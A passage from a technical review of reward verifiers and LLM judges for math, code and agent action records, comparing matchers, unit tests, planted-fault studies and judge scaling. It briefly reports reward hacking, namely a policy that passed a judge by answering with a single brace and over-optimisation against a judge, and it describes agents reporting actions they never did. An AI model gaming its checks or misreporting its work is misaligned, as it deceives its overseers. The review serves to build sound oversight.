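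This is strong evidence for trusting o3 when the two disagree, but it doesn't measure o3's general accuracy, because the benchmark leaves out every answer that both verifiers misjudged. The benchmark also includes many false passes by the matcher. People marked 93 of the answers as not equivalent to the reference, and since o3 made only about ten mistakes, math-verify must have wrongly accepted at least 83 of them. The sampling was designed to find such cases, so they may be rare in practice. Still, a matcher with a precision of 0.99 on short answers may be less precise on matrices.

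### Rechecking only what the matcher rejects

When a matcher accepts an answer to an ordinary math problem, the answer is nearly always correct, so a judge can recheck only those it rejects. TinyV does this with a small model.

Xu and colleagues first looked at how often the matcher Prime Verifier wrongly rejected answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Two larger models reviewed 226,000 rejections, and both considered 38.5% of the answers correct. People checked 200 of these and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract makes it sound like a share of all responses. The DeepSeek model answered about 250,000 problems four times each, so if nearly all the answers had the required format, the matcher rejected about 10% of the correct ones. That is close to the 10.4% on MATH-500.

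Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to make the same decision, using 159,000 examples. Half were correct answers, including variants that a larger model had written to cover more formats. The resulting model, TinyV, takes the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False" without reasoning. A version that reasoned first was too slow for training. TinyV runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, and its output then determines the reward. Answers that Prime Verifier accepts get a reward of 1. Adding TinyV increased training time by about 6%.

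Two policies trained with TinyV scored an average of 2.6 and 2.8 points higher across four benchmarks than policies trained with Prime Verifier alone. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, where they scored 10.0 and 6.4 points higher, compared with an average of 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other three benchmarks. An LLM graded HardVerify-Math, while a matcher graded the others, so some of the larger gain could come from answers that LLMs tend to accept.

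The danger is that the judge also turns correct rejections into false passes. If the matcher makes no false passes of its own, adding the judge changes Youden's J, the measure of reward strength introduced earlier, by

$$\Delta J = m s - q$$

where $m$ is the share of right answers that the matcher rejects, $s$ is the share of those that the judge rescues, and $q$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes. With the rule checker from the MATH-500 measurement, $m$ is 0.104, so even a judge that rescued every correct answer would weaken the reward if it passed more than 10.4% of the wrong ones. The LLM verifier from that measurement, with its 33.6% false passes, would cut J from 0.90 to 0.66 at best.

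Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-pass rate is unreported, so this calculation can't be done for it. The check on 200 answers tested the two larger models that labelled the data, not TinyV. Huang and colleagues give enough information for a rough estimate for a similar combination. On one dataset, math-verify missed 6.5% of the correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted half of those and passed about 1.6% of the wrong answers, which raises J by a little under 0.02. The same judge lowered precision from 0.988 to 0.954 on a harder dataset, Skywork-OR1.

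A developer should also measure $q$ again during training. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, the policy learned to answer with a single "{", which a fine-tuned judge accepted as correct.

### Unit tests and judges of code

Unit tests have the opposite weakness, since they can accept incorrect programs. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tests check it on [3, 7, 2] and [5]. A program that starts with `best = 0` and replaces `best` whenever it finds a larger number returns 7 and 5, so it passes both tests. But for [−4, −1] it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

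A correct program passes every valid test, but a wrong one also passes if none of the tests exposes its mistake. If a program fails on 5% of possible inputs, it has an 86% chance of passing three randomly chosen tests and a 0.6% chance of passing a hundred. Unusual inputs, such as empty lists and negative numbers, tend to trigger bugs, so a few well-chosen tests can catch more mistakes than many ordinary ones.

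Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of unit tests' failure to catch incorrect code. Expanding the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, by a factor of 80 lowered models' success rates by up to 19–29%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, an attacker making repeated attempts found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Ordinary wrong fixes probably pass less often, but a policy in training also makes repeated attempts.

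More tests don't always help, because the added tests can reject correct programs. MBPP is another set of short Python tasks, and its original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. When an LLM wrote tests to cover what the existing tests missed in one set of coding tasks, 61.9% of its tests wrongly rejected the known correct fix.

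An LLM judge can read a program instead of running it. It might notice that starting a search for the maximum with `best = 0` fails when every number is negative, without needing a test for that case. It can also spot a program that simply returns the expected answers to the tests. But unit tests run the program, so they avoid the mistakes a judge can make when working out what each step of a long program does to the data. A single mistake of this kind can change the judge's verdict.

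A judge of code also usually has no answer to compare with, since two correct programs can look very different, so in effect it has to solve much of the problem itself. In VerifyBench, removing the reference answer lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 90% to 74%. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without references that wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct responses in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. Its error-detection recall also fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged got stronger. These results aren't specific to code, but a judge that reads a program without running it faces the same difficulty. Even on learners' exercises, most of the judges in Jain and colleagues' study missed most of the invalid feedback.

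For code, execution should normally decide whether a program fails. A judge is more useful for reviewing the programs that pass, because most unit test errors are wrong programs that pass. TinyV does the reverse and uses its judge to review rejected answers. The judge could also suggest an input that would break the program, and running the program on that input would test the suggestion without relying on the judge's reading of the code.

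### What determines the direction of the errors

Answer matchers reject some correct answers because they recognise only some of the ways to write them, while unit tests accept some faulty programs because they check only some of what a program does. Other rule checkers can also accept wrong answers. In a logic task in Gupta and Joshi's survey, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule. Even a proof checker such as Lean certifies only the formal statement it receives, which may not express the original problem.

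The direction of error is less predictable for models. General LLM judges usually err towards accepting answers, particularly when they have no reference answer, but general-verifier mostly rejected good answers on HardVerify-Math. In another test in the survey, AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, but in the test by Tao and colleagues it passed between 18% and 46% of wrong answers, depending on the cut-off. The wrong answers in the first test were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to catch, like the deliberate violations in SEQUOR.

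A well-configured matcher is the safer reward for numbers and short expressions. A judge can recheck the answers the matcher rejects if tests show that the judge passes few of the policy's own wrong answers. Scientific answers with units and answers in words need a judge that is given the reference answer, because matchers reject too many correct ones.

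## Checking agents' long outputs and action records

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a file editor or a hospital database and reading the results. Its judge may have to read a long report, or a record of every message, tool call and result, which is much more material than a mathematics answer or a short program. The evidence for a single requirement can be scattered throughout that material.

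A good final message can also hide a bad process. Suppose a company tells its support agent to check that an order is eligible before refunding it. The agent skips the check, but the order happens to be eligible, so the customer gets the right amount and a polite reply. A judge can catch the skipped check only by reading the whole record and noticing that a step is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong sentence.

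*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, notes that agents' action records can run to hundreds of steps, while the usual automatic checks look only at the final state. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that automatic verifiers agreed with people less often about how an agent worked than about whether it succeeded. The paper attributes this to judging a process being more subjective, so some of the gap probably reflects disagreement among people.

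### Judges and people on RuVerBench

Peng, Qi and colleagues built RuVerBench to measure how well LLM judges check agents' long outputs and action records, and described it in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026). Two of them also worked on VERIF, whose first author is a different Peng. The benchmark has 2,458 checks, each with an agent's output, one rubric and a human yes/no label. The agents' research reports average 7,100 tokens, and the coding agents' records average 49,400.

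A hired professional team and an internal team separately labelled every check. They agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The instructions required positive evidence, so an agent's plan to run the tests didn't count as running them. Before labelling, the researchers removed about 6% of the rubrics as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Judges would probably do worse on a training set that still contained such rubrics.

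The table gives balanced accuracy for the best judge in each domain and for the two human groups.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 1,615 | 843 |
| Share satisfied | 39% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Average of the two groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

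The best LLM judges seem about as good as people at checking research reports. They also look comparable on coding records, but the human average of 90.5% there combines two groups with very different scores. GPT-5.4 beat one group and scored more than five points below the other. Both groups' labels also went into the final labels, which slightly inflates the human scores.

The coding scores are based on only 145 violations. The overall score weights four categories equally, and two of them, planning and tool use, have about 90 checks each. If violations are spread evenly, each of those two categories has about 16, and missing one more would lower a judge's overall score by about 0.8 points. One or two violations could therefore account for the gap between 89.4% and 90.5%.

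Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which way a judge errs. If GPT-5.4 had the same recall on satisfied and violated rubrics, it would catch 130 of the 145 violations in the coding records but also flag 74 of the 698 satisfied rubrics, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

### Partial fulfilment and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations for their wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. In the first, the judge passes work that only partly meets the rubric. One rubric required a table row on a particular study to include its title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, but none of the required items. Another rubric required a coding agent to read any file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading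 it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed this because the agent already knew what was in the file, which may be a sensible reason but doesn't satisfy the rubric.

In the other pattern, the judge invents extra requirements, which leads to false rejections rather than the false passes caused by partial fulfilment. For example, one report satisfied its rubric by describing how GitHub filters out suggestions that match public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked it as failing because it never called the filter a necessary mitigation measure.

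The same judge can be strict on one kind of output and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, often treating optional steps as compulsory, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding records but strict about facts and formatting in reports. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias they measured on one kind of output applies to another.

Strong judges also make mostly different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both judges made, roughly 30% of one judge's mistakes were also the other's. Two judges that each erred independently on one check in ten would overlap by only about 5%, so some checks are hard for all of them. A second judge would still disagree with about two thirds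 of the first judge's errors, so developers can have people review the verdicts on which the two disagree.

### The cost of batching

With records this long, checking several rubrics in one call greatly reduces the number of tokens the judge processes. If a policy produces 16 records of average length for one task and each has five rubrics, the judge processes about four million tokens when each rubric gets a separate call. Checking all five rubrics for a record in one call reduces this to about 800,000.

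Peng and colleagues tested the effect of batching several rubrics into one call, using six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, batching four rubrics changed balanced accuracy by less than two points in either direction. On coding records, every judge lost accuracy when a call contained four or five rubrics. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two rubrics and 31 with four. It scored 84.3% on the full set of coding records, so a loss of 31 points would leave it close to random guessing. GLM-5.1 lost only 5 points with two rubrics but 35 with five.

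The exact figures are unreliable because a fifth of the coding checks would contain only about 29 violations. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 6.6 points with three rubrics per call but lost 21.7 with five. Still, the losses are large and consistent enough to matter, and they far exceed the gains from a majority vote over repeated verdicts, which were a few points at best. A developer can probably batch rubrics safely for research reports after a small test, but one rubric per call is the better default for long action records.

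Telling the judge to pass only work that explicitly and completely met the requirements raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A stricter prompt may correct a lenient judge but make an already strict one worse, so it needs to be tested on each judge.

### Planting known faults

Labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours of skilled work. Researchers can test a judge with less work by introducing one known fault into a correct record and checking whether the judge detects it. Two studies from late 2026 did this and also ran rule checkers on the same records.

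*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer support desk with a written refund procedure. A script followed the procedure correctly to produce 100 clean records. Another program planted 300 faults, 50 of each of six types, and reran the edited tool calls to keep their results realistic. Mohammadi compared a set of eight rules and two small judges from 2024, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

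| Checker | Faults caught | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, checking every step | 85.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking every step | 99.0% | 100% |

The rules caught every fault of four types: a skipped eligibility check, a refund of the wrong amount, an invented product code and an agent that stopped too early. They caught no faults of the other two types, which no rule covered. In one, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. In the other, it added an invented promise to its reply.

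Llama 3.1 8B has the highest recall in the table but is useless as a judge, because it also flagged every clean record. Mohammadi corrects for this by taking the share of faulty copies that a judge flags and subtracting the share of the clean originals that it flags. This *paired discrimination* is Youden's J, the measure of reward strength introduced earlier, calculated on matched records. It was about +0.83 for the judge that checked every step and −0.01 for Llama.

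It also shows that recall can be misleading when a judge sees only the reply. Four of the fault types left the reply unchanged. The reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these cases, but it flagged exactly the same share of the clean originals, so all of the apparent detections were false alarms.

When Qwen2.5 checked every step, it caught all 50 cases where the agent failed to read the policy. The rules had missed these cases. But it caught only nine of the 50 invented promises, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence, an apology with a voucher. In one case it missed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps correctly but passed the record with a stated confidence of 0.92. Because the rules also missed the invented promises, adding them to this judge would raise the number of faults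 caught only from 257 to 259.

### Planted faults in clinical records

The combination worked better in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), where agents retrieved lab results and placed orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in 193 verified records and tested six open-weight judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The table shows the share of faults the judges caught when they saw the full record and checked it step by step.

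| Fault | Number | Rule checker | Judges, average | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
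| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87%* | 97%* |

Every row but the last shows why the two methods complement each other. The checker missed every wrong code and most wrong units, but the majority of judges caught them all. The judges missed some ignored results and some actions that never happened, and the checker caught those.

The asterisked figures in the bottom row don't match their column headings. The 87% is for the majority of judges alone, and the 97% is for that majority together with the rule checker. The average judge caught 84% of all faults.

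The combination missed about a dozen faults. All of them must be misreported values, where the agent gives a number that contradicts the hospital record, because the checker or the majority caught every fault of the other types. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed faulty agent records. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged such a contradiction but still called the agent's record safe.

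When given the full record, the judges flagged 6–8% of clean records on average, depending on the instructions. In the set-up used for the table, individual judges flagged 1% to 14%. The checker flagged none because records had to pass it to count as clean, so the combination's false-alarm rate could be higher in ordinary use.

As in the earlier worked example, warnings become less reliable as faults become rarer. The strongest judge's warnings would be right 63% of the time if 5% of records contained a fault, but only 25% of the time if 1% did.

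Both studies planted one fault at a time, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B run the support desk for 60 episodes. The rules and an outcome check found 13 faulty episodes, and the agent had stopped too early in all of them. A rerun of the step-by-step judge flagged six of the 13, although the judge had flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read as if the issue had been resolved. Planted faults help identify what a judge misses, but recall measured on them is probably higher than recall on a real policy's faults.

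### What to show the judge

Ghafouri also varied how much of the record the judges saw. The table gives the results for the same step-by-step instruction.

| The judge sees | Clean records flagged | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Also the hospital system's responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
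| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Seeing the hospital system's responses helped the judge a lot, because a judge can't tell that an agent misreported a potassium level without seeing the real one. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the agent's account of a wrong number makes it more believable. For training, the results of tool calls should come before the agent's explanation of them.

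How well a judge detects faults depends on the question it is asked as well as the evidence it is shown. Mohammadi showed Qwen2.5 every step the agent took. For faults that left the reply unchanged, discrimination was 0.69 when the prompt asked only whether the reply was good, and 1.00 when it asked the model to check each step.

Judges also need evidence to check written answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that was asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give a cost. A judge found nothing wrong in three attempts without the passages, but when given them, it found that one listed a price of $100–300 per square foot.

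Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 166 answers in which people had marked the errors. They gave it every combination of the question, the source and a list of requirements, then averaged what each contributed. The source raised error-detection recall by 0.322. The list of requirements mainly reduced false alarms, and the question neither improved recall nor reduced false alarms.

That figure should be treated with caution, because the researchers chose this three-way comparison after a planned four-way one had failed to support their prediction. The comparison also relies on a small model to decide whether a judge's complaint matched a marked error. On a larger sample, a stricter method based on quoted text gave the judge 95% recall without the source and 92% with it. Recall was higher without the source because the judge then quotes so much text that it includes many errors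 by accident.

The result on 1,100 human-labeled claims is firmer because it needs no such matching. Giving three judges the source document raised their balanced accuracy from 56.5–58.7% to 77.5–79.5%. The document clearly helps, but part of the gain comes from judges no longer marking correct statements as wrong.

Kumar and colleagues found that a judge shown only the three source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the text, kept 98% of its recall but raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite them for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by only half a point. Selecting nearby text is riskier for action records, since a skipped step leaves no text to select.

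Giving a judge extra material can make it less accurate. When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, it flagged 31% of correct sentences. Adding a correct human-written summary raised this to 70%, apparently because the judge treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help on questions with only one right answer.

### When the judge trusts an incomplete record

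Giving a judge an official record can also stop it from looking at other evidence. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. The judges saw the dates and summaries of both documents and, in some tests, a line from a register of replacements. With a correct register, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

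The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the register, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete register | With a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

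All four judges did worse with the register than without it. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of them, but it also brought back false alarms about documents still in force.

A program could check the register without a language model and would have caught the 24 replacements that the register still listed. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the other 24 from the documents alone. Running the two separately would have caught 47 of the 48, compared with 33 when GPT-5.5 was given the incomplete register. It would also have raised more false alarms, since GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 valid citations when it worked from the documents alone. A developer can have code check the register and use the judge only for cases that the register doesn't settle.

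### What to leave to rules

Code should check requirements that leave a definite trace, such as whether the agent made the required calls in the right order, for the right patient and with the right amount. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) splits the checks on coding agents between a program and an LLM judge. The program compares files before and after a run to find unwanted edits, deletions and changes to a function's inputs. The judge reads the logs to decide whether the agent inspected the right files, changed its environment unnecessarily, wasted resources or failed the task.

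Code can also inspect things a screenshot doesn't show, such as a saved setting or the contents of a file. In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), programs that read an application's internal state matched human judgements more closely than an LLM judge did, especially when success depended on fine details of that state. The comparison favours code somewhat, because the researchers kept only tasks whose results a program could check.

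Rules can reject good work when there are several acceptable ways to do a task. Mohammadi added a rule that required an exact order of tool calls. It caught all 50 cases where the agent hadn't read the policy, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real episodes that the original rules had passed. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), an older test on web tasks, likewise found that rules underestimated how often agents succeeded, in one case because the answer had to match "Acadia National Park" exactly. The LLM judges in that test were too lenient, and at least 30% of the runs they marked as successful were failures.

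Claims in the final message need a separate check. The judge missed the invented promises while checking the procedure, and RuVerBench's batching results suggest that adding more questions to the same call would make the judge less reliable. A separate call could list each claim in the reply and look for the tool result that supports it, although Mohammadi didn't test this.

Judges aren't always reliable on requirements that depend on meaning, either. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a judge to check whether a flight-booking agent followed four policies, including getting explicit confirmation and not revealing internal pricing. The verdicts were part of the reward for a second model trained to provoke violations. The researchers observed over-optimisation, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge rather than do the task. After a study with human labels, they rescored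 every method with fixed rules.

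## Testing whether a stronger base model closes the gap

A developer whose judge misses too many violations can replace it with a stronger one. A stronger judge can be a larger model, a newer model, a model that reasons more before giving its verdict, or a vote over several verdicts. These options differ in cost and correct different kinds of error.

### Size and generation

Wen and colleagues tested several sizes and generations of the same model families on IF-RewardBench, whose labels come mostly from people. The table gives each judge's F1 on violations and its rank correlation with the human ordering. The two columns in between are rough estimates, calculated the same way as the earlier estimate for Gemini-3-Pro.

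| Judge | F1, violations | Violations caught | Met constraints rejected | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.151 | 11% | 13% | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.251 | 17% | 7% | 0.181 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.297 | 31% | 26% | 0.089 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.335 | 25% | 8% | 0.238 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.282 | 19% | 6% | 0.230 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.336 | 24% | 6% | 0.285 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.455 | 36% | 7% | 0.356 |
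| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 43% | 6% | 0.422 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 54% | 8% | 0.525 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.628 | 54% | 6% | 0.519 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.660 | 59% | 6% | 0.572 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 60% | 5% | 0.609 |
| People | 0.744 | 68% | 5% | 0.755 |

More parameters helped only a little. Qwen2.5 72B is about ten times the size of Qwen2.5 7B and still missed more than four fifths of the violations. In the Llama pair, the larger model seems to have caught slightly fewer violations than the smaller one, but its rank correlation was much higher because it rejected far fewer of the constraints that responses had met. GPT-5 mini did about as well as the larger GPT-5.1.

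Moving to a newer generation made more difference than adding parameters. Qwen3 8B scored higher than Qwen2.5 72B, which has about nine times as many parameters. Reasoning explains some of this, since the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering and the Qwen2.5 models didn't. But even with reasoning switched off, Qwen3 32B had a rank correlation of 0.253, compared with 0.181 for Qwen2.5 72B. However, QwQ-32B caught more violations than Qwen3 32B, a slightly newer model with the same number of parameters.

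Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked 18 judges on RuVerBench, their benchmark of agents' reports and coding records. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, had a balanced accuracy of 51.6% on research reports, barely above chance. Qwen3.5 9B, which is only slightly larger, reached 88.1%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 9 billion to 122 billion parameters raised balanced accuracy by only 1.2 points on reports and 3.4 on coding records. The 27-billion-parameter version beat the 35-billion one on both, perhaps because the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

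A newer judge can also look better because it is stricter. *OSReward*, from July 2026, tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of agents operating a computer. Its hard set contains 284 of these records, mostly ones on which human annotators at first disagreed.

| Judge | All records: balanced accuracy | Hard: failures caught | Hard: successes passed | Hard: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 17.2% | 90.7% | 53.9% |
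| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 64.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.8% | 67.7% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 65.2% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |

Error-detection recall, the share of failures the judge caught, rose on the hard set from 17% with GPT-4o to 65% with GPT-5. But the share of successful runs that the judge passed fell by about the same amount, so GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at telling successes from failures. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were better at this. The two Claude versions differ by about one point, which means little because the hard set has only 86 successful runs.

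Training a small model for the task can help more than adding parameters. Qwen3-VL 235B caught 2.5% of the hard failures. OS-Shepherd-9B, a judge that *OSReward* trained on nearly 100,000 judged records, caught 57.6% and had a balanced accuracy of 61.9%, close to GPT-5.4's. Strong LLM judges supplied the training labels, and *OSReward* kept a record only when those judges agreed almost unanimously. This filter removes doubtful labels but would miss a mistake that all the judges made.

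### When the better model is not the better judge

A model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it judges. On the hard set of RUBRICEVAL, which tests single criteria, Pan and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 75.9% for the open model gpt-oss-120b, 72.3% for GPT-5.1 and 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As explained earlier, the way this set was selected puts Claude at a disadvantage, but not GPT-5.1, gpt-oss-120b, o3-mini (70.2%) or GPT-4o (56.0%). Size doesn't explain the order either, since Qwen3-235B scored 63.9%, less than the much smaller gpt-oss-120b. Among the judges that took no part in the labelling, those that reason at length before answering did best.

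The ranking of the judges also changes with the material. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested four judges from late 2026 on eleven existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 94.7% on JudgeBench, where one of two responses is objectively correct. On 243 pairs of responses to long inputs, it chose correctly 71.8% of the time, slightly below the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 (73.0%) and about 11 points below GPT-5.6 with reasoning (82.7%).

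On one task, a stronger judge brought no benefit. Subramanian compared judges' scores with people's ratings of how helpful 300 responses were. The rank correlation was 0.44 for Haiku 5.5 and 0.43 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, GPT-5.6 with reasoning and Opus 5.5. Six *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, did slightly better, with correlations of up to 0.50. This is a reason to doubt that inconsistent human ratings limit the correlation to 0.44, although the confidence intervals overlap, so the decision models may not really be better.

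### Reasoning before the verdict

Letting a judge reason before it answers can matter as much as the choice of model. Switching off GLM-4.6's reasoning cut its rank correlation on IF-RewardBench by about a third, to the same level as Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, with reasoning on.

Judges are more accurate when they write even a short explanation before the verdict. Pan and colleagues tested two judges on a sample of RUBRICEVAL, with and without this explanation, and with either one call for the whole list of criteria or a separate call for each. The table gives their balanced accuracy.

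| Judge | One call, verdicts only | One call, with reasons | Separate calls, verdicts only | Separate calls, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Qwen2.5-32B, when run with separate calls and asked for reasons, beat GPT-4.1 run without either by 14 points, so omitting both can erase the benefit of a stronger model. GPT-4.1's measured gains from separate calls and reasons may be too high, because it helped write the benchmark's labels using the same method. But Qwen2.5-32B, which had no part in the labelling, gained about as much from giving reasons.

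Using separate calls and asking for reasons also makes judges agree more. Pan and colleagues had three judges check the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. With one call and no reasons, the share of satisfied constraints ranged from 55% according to GPT-5.1 to 80% according to GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%, which is still a 12-point difference due only to the choice of judge.

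The results for the newer judges in Subramanian's study show where longer reasoning helps. On LLMBar, a judge picks which of two responses follows an instruction better. On RewardBench 2, it picks the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on the other two benchmarks.

| Judge | Reasoning | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
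| Qwen3.5-4B | on | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | off | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | off | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | on | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | on | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

A 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning on JudgeBench and beat Haiku 5.5 on all three benchmarks. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's own score by nearly nine points on JudgeBench but by less than two on LLMBar, probably because a judge has to solve the problem to choose correctly on JudgeBench, while LLMBar mostly requires careful reading, which GPT-5.6 already does well without reasoning. Reasoning also reduced the share of GPT-5.6's JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the order of the responses was swapped, from 9.7% to 1.4%.

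Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. On JudgeBench, reasoning raised the price of 1,000 GPT-5.6 verdicts from $3.29 to $6.76. The small Qwen model took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop chip, even though Subramanian capped its reasoning at 4,000 tokens. A data-centre chip would be much faster, but a judge that writes thousands of tokens per verdict can still slow down a training run.

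Making a judge reason for longer helps less than getting it to reason in the first place. *OSReward* found that a stronger thinking setting added a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the best ones. GPT-5.5 improved steadily but only slightly as its reasoning effort was raised.

### Repeated votes from one judge

A developer can also ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Wen and colleagues' test, this raised GLM-4.6's rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.460 with three votes and 0.484 with five. Seven votes added nothing, and nine gave 0.480. Qwen3 32B gained about 0.01 from three votes and no more after that. On RuVerBench, too, judges made most of their gains within the first three to five votes. GLM-4.6 with five votes still ranked responses less accurately than GPT-5 mini with one.

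The gains level off because voting removes only the variation between runs. Suppose a judge catches three violations in 90%, 60% and 20% of runs, respectively. The table shows the chance that a majority vote catches each.

| | One vote | Three votes | Five votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation A | 90% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Violation B | 60% | 65% | 68% | 100% |
| Violation C | 20% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
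| Average | 57% | 57% | 58% | 67% |

Voting makes the judge more likely to catch violations it usually catches, but less likely to catch those it usually misses. This weakens the training signal against violation C. A single vote would penalise it one time in five, which gives the policy some reason to avoid it, but with five votes the policy is almost certain to be rewarded for it.

Averaging numerical scores also helps by breaking ties. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested judges without reasoning, which scored each of the four responses in RewardBench 2 from 1 to 10, and counted a tie for first place as an error. Averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gained 14.4 points to reach 79.2%, and the smallest version, nano, gained 19.1 points to reach 71.4%. Averaging just three scores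 achieved most of the gain.

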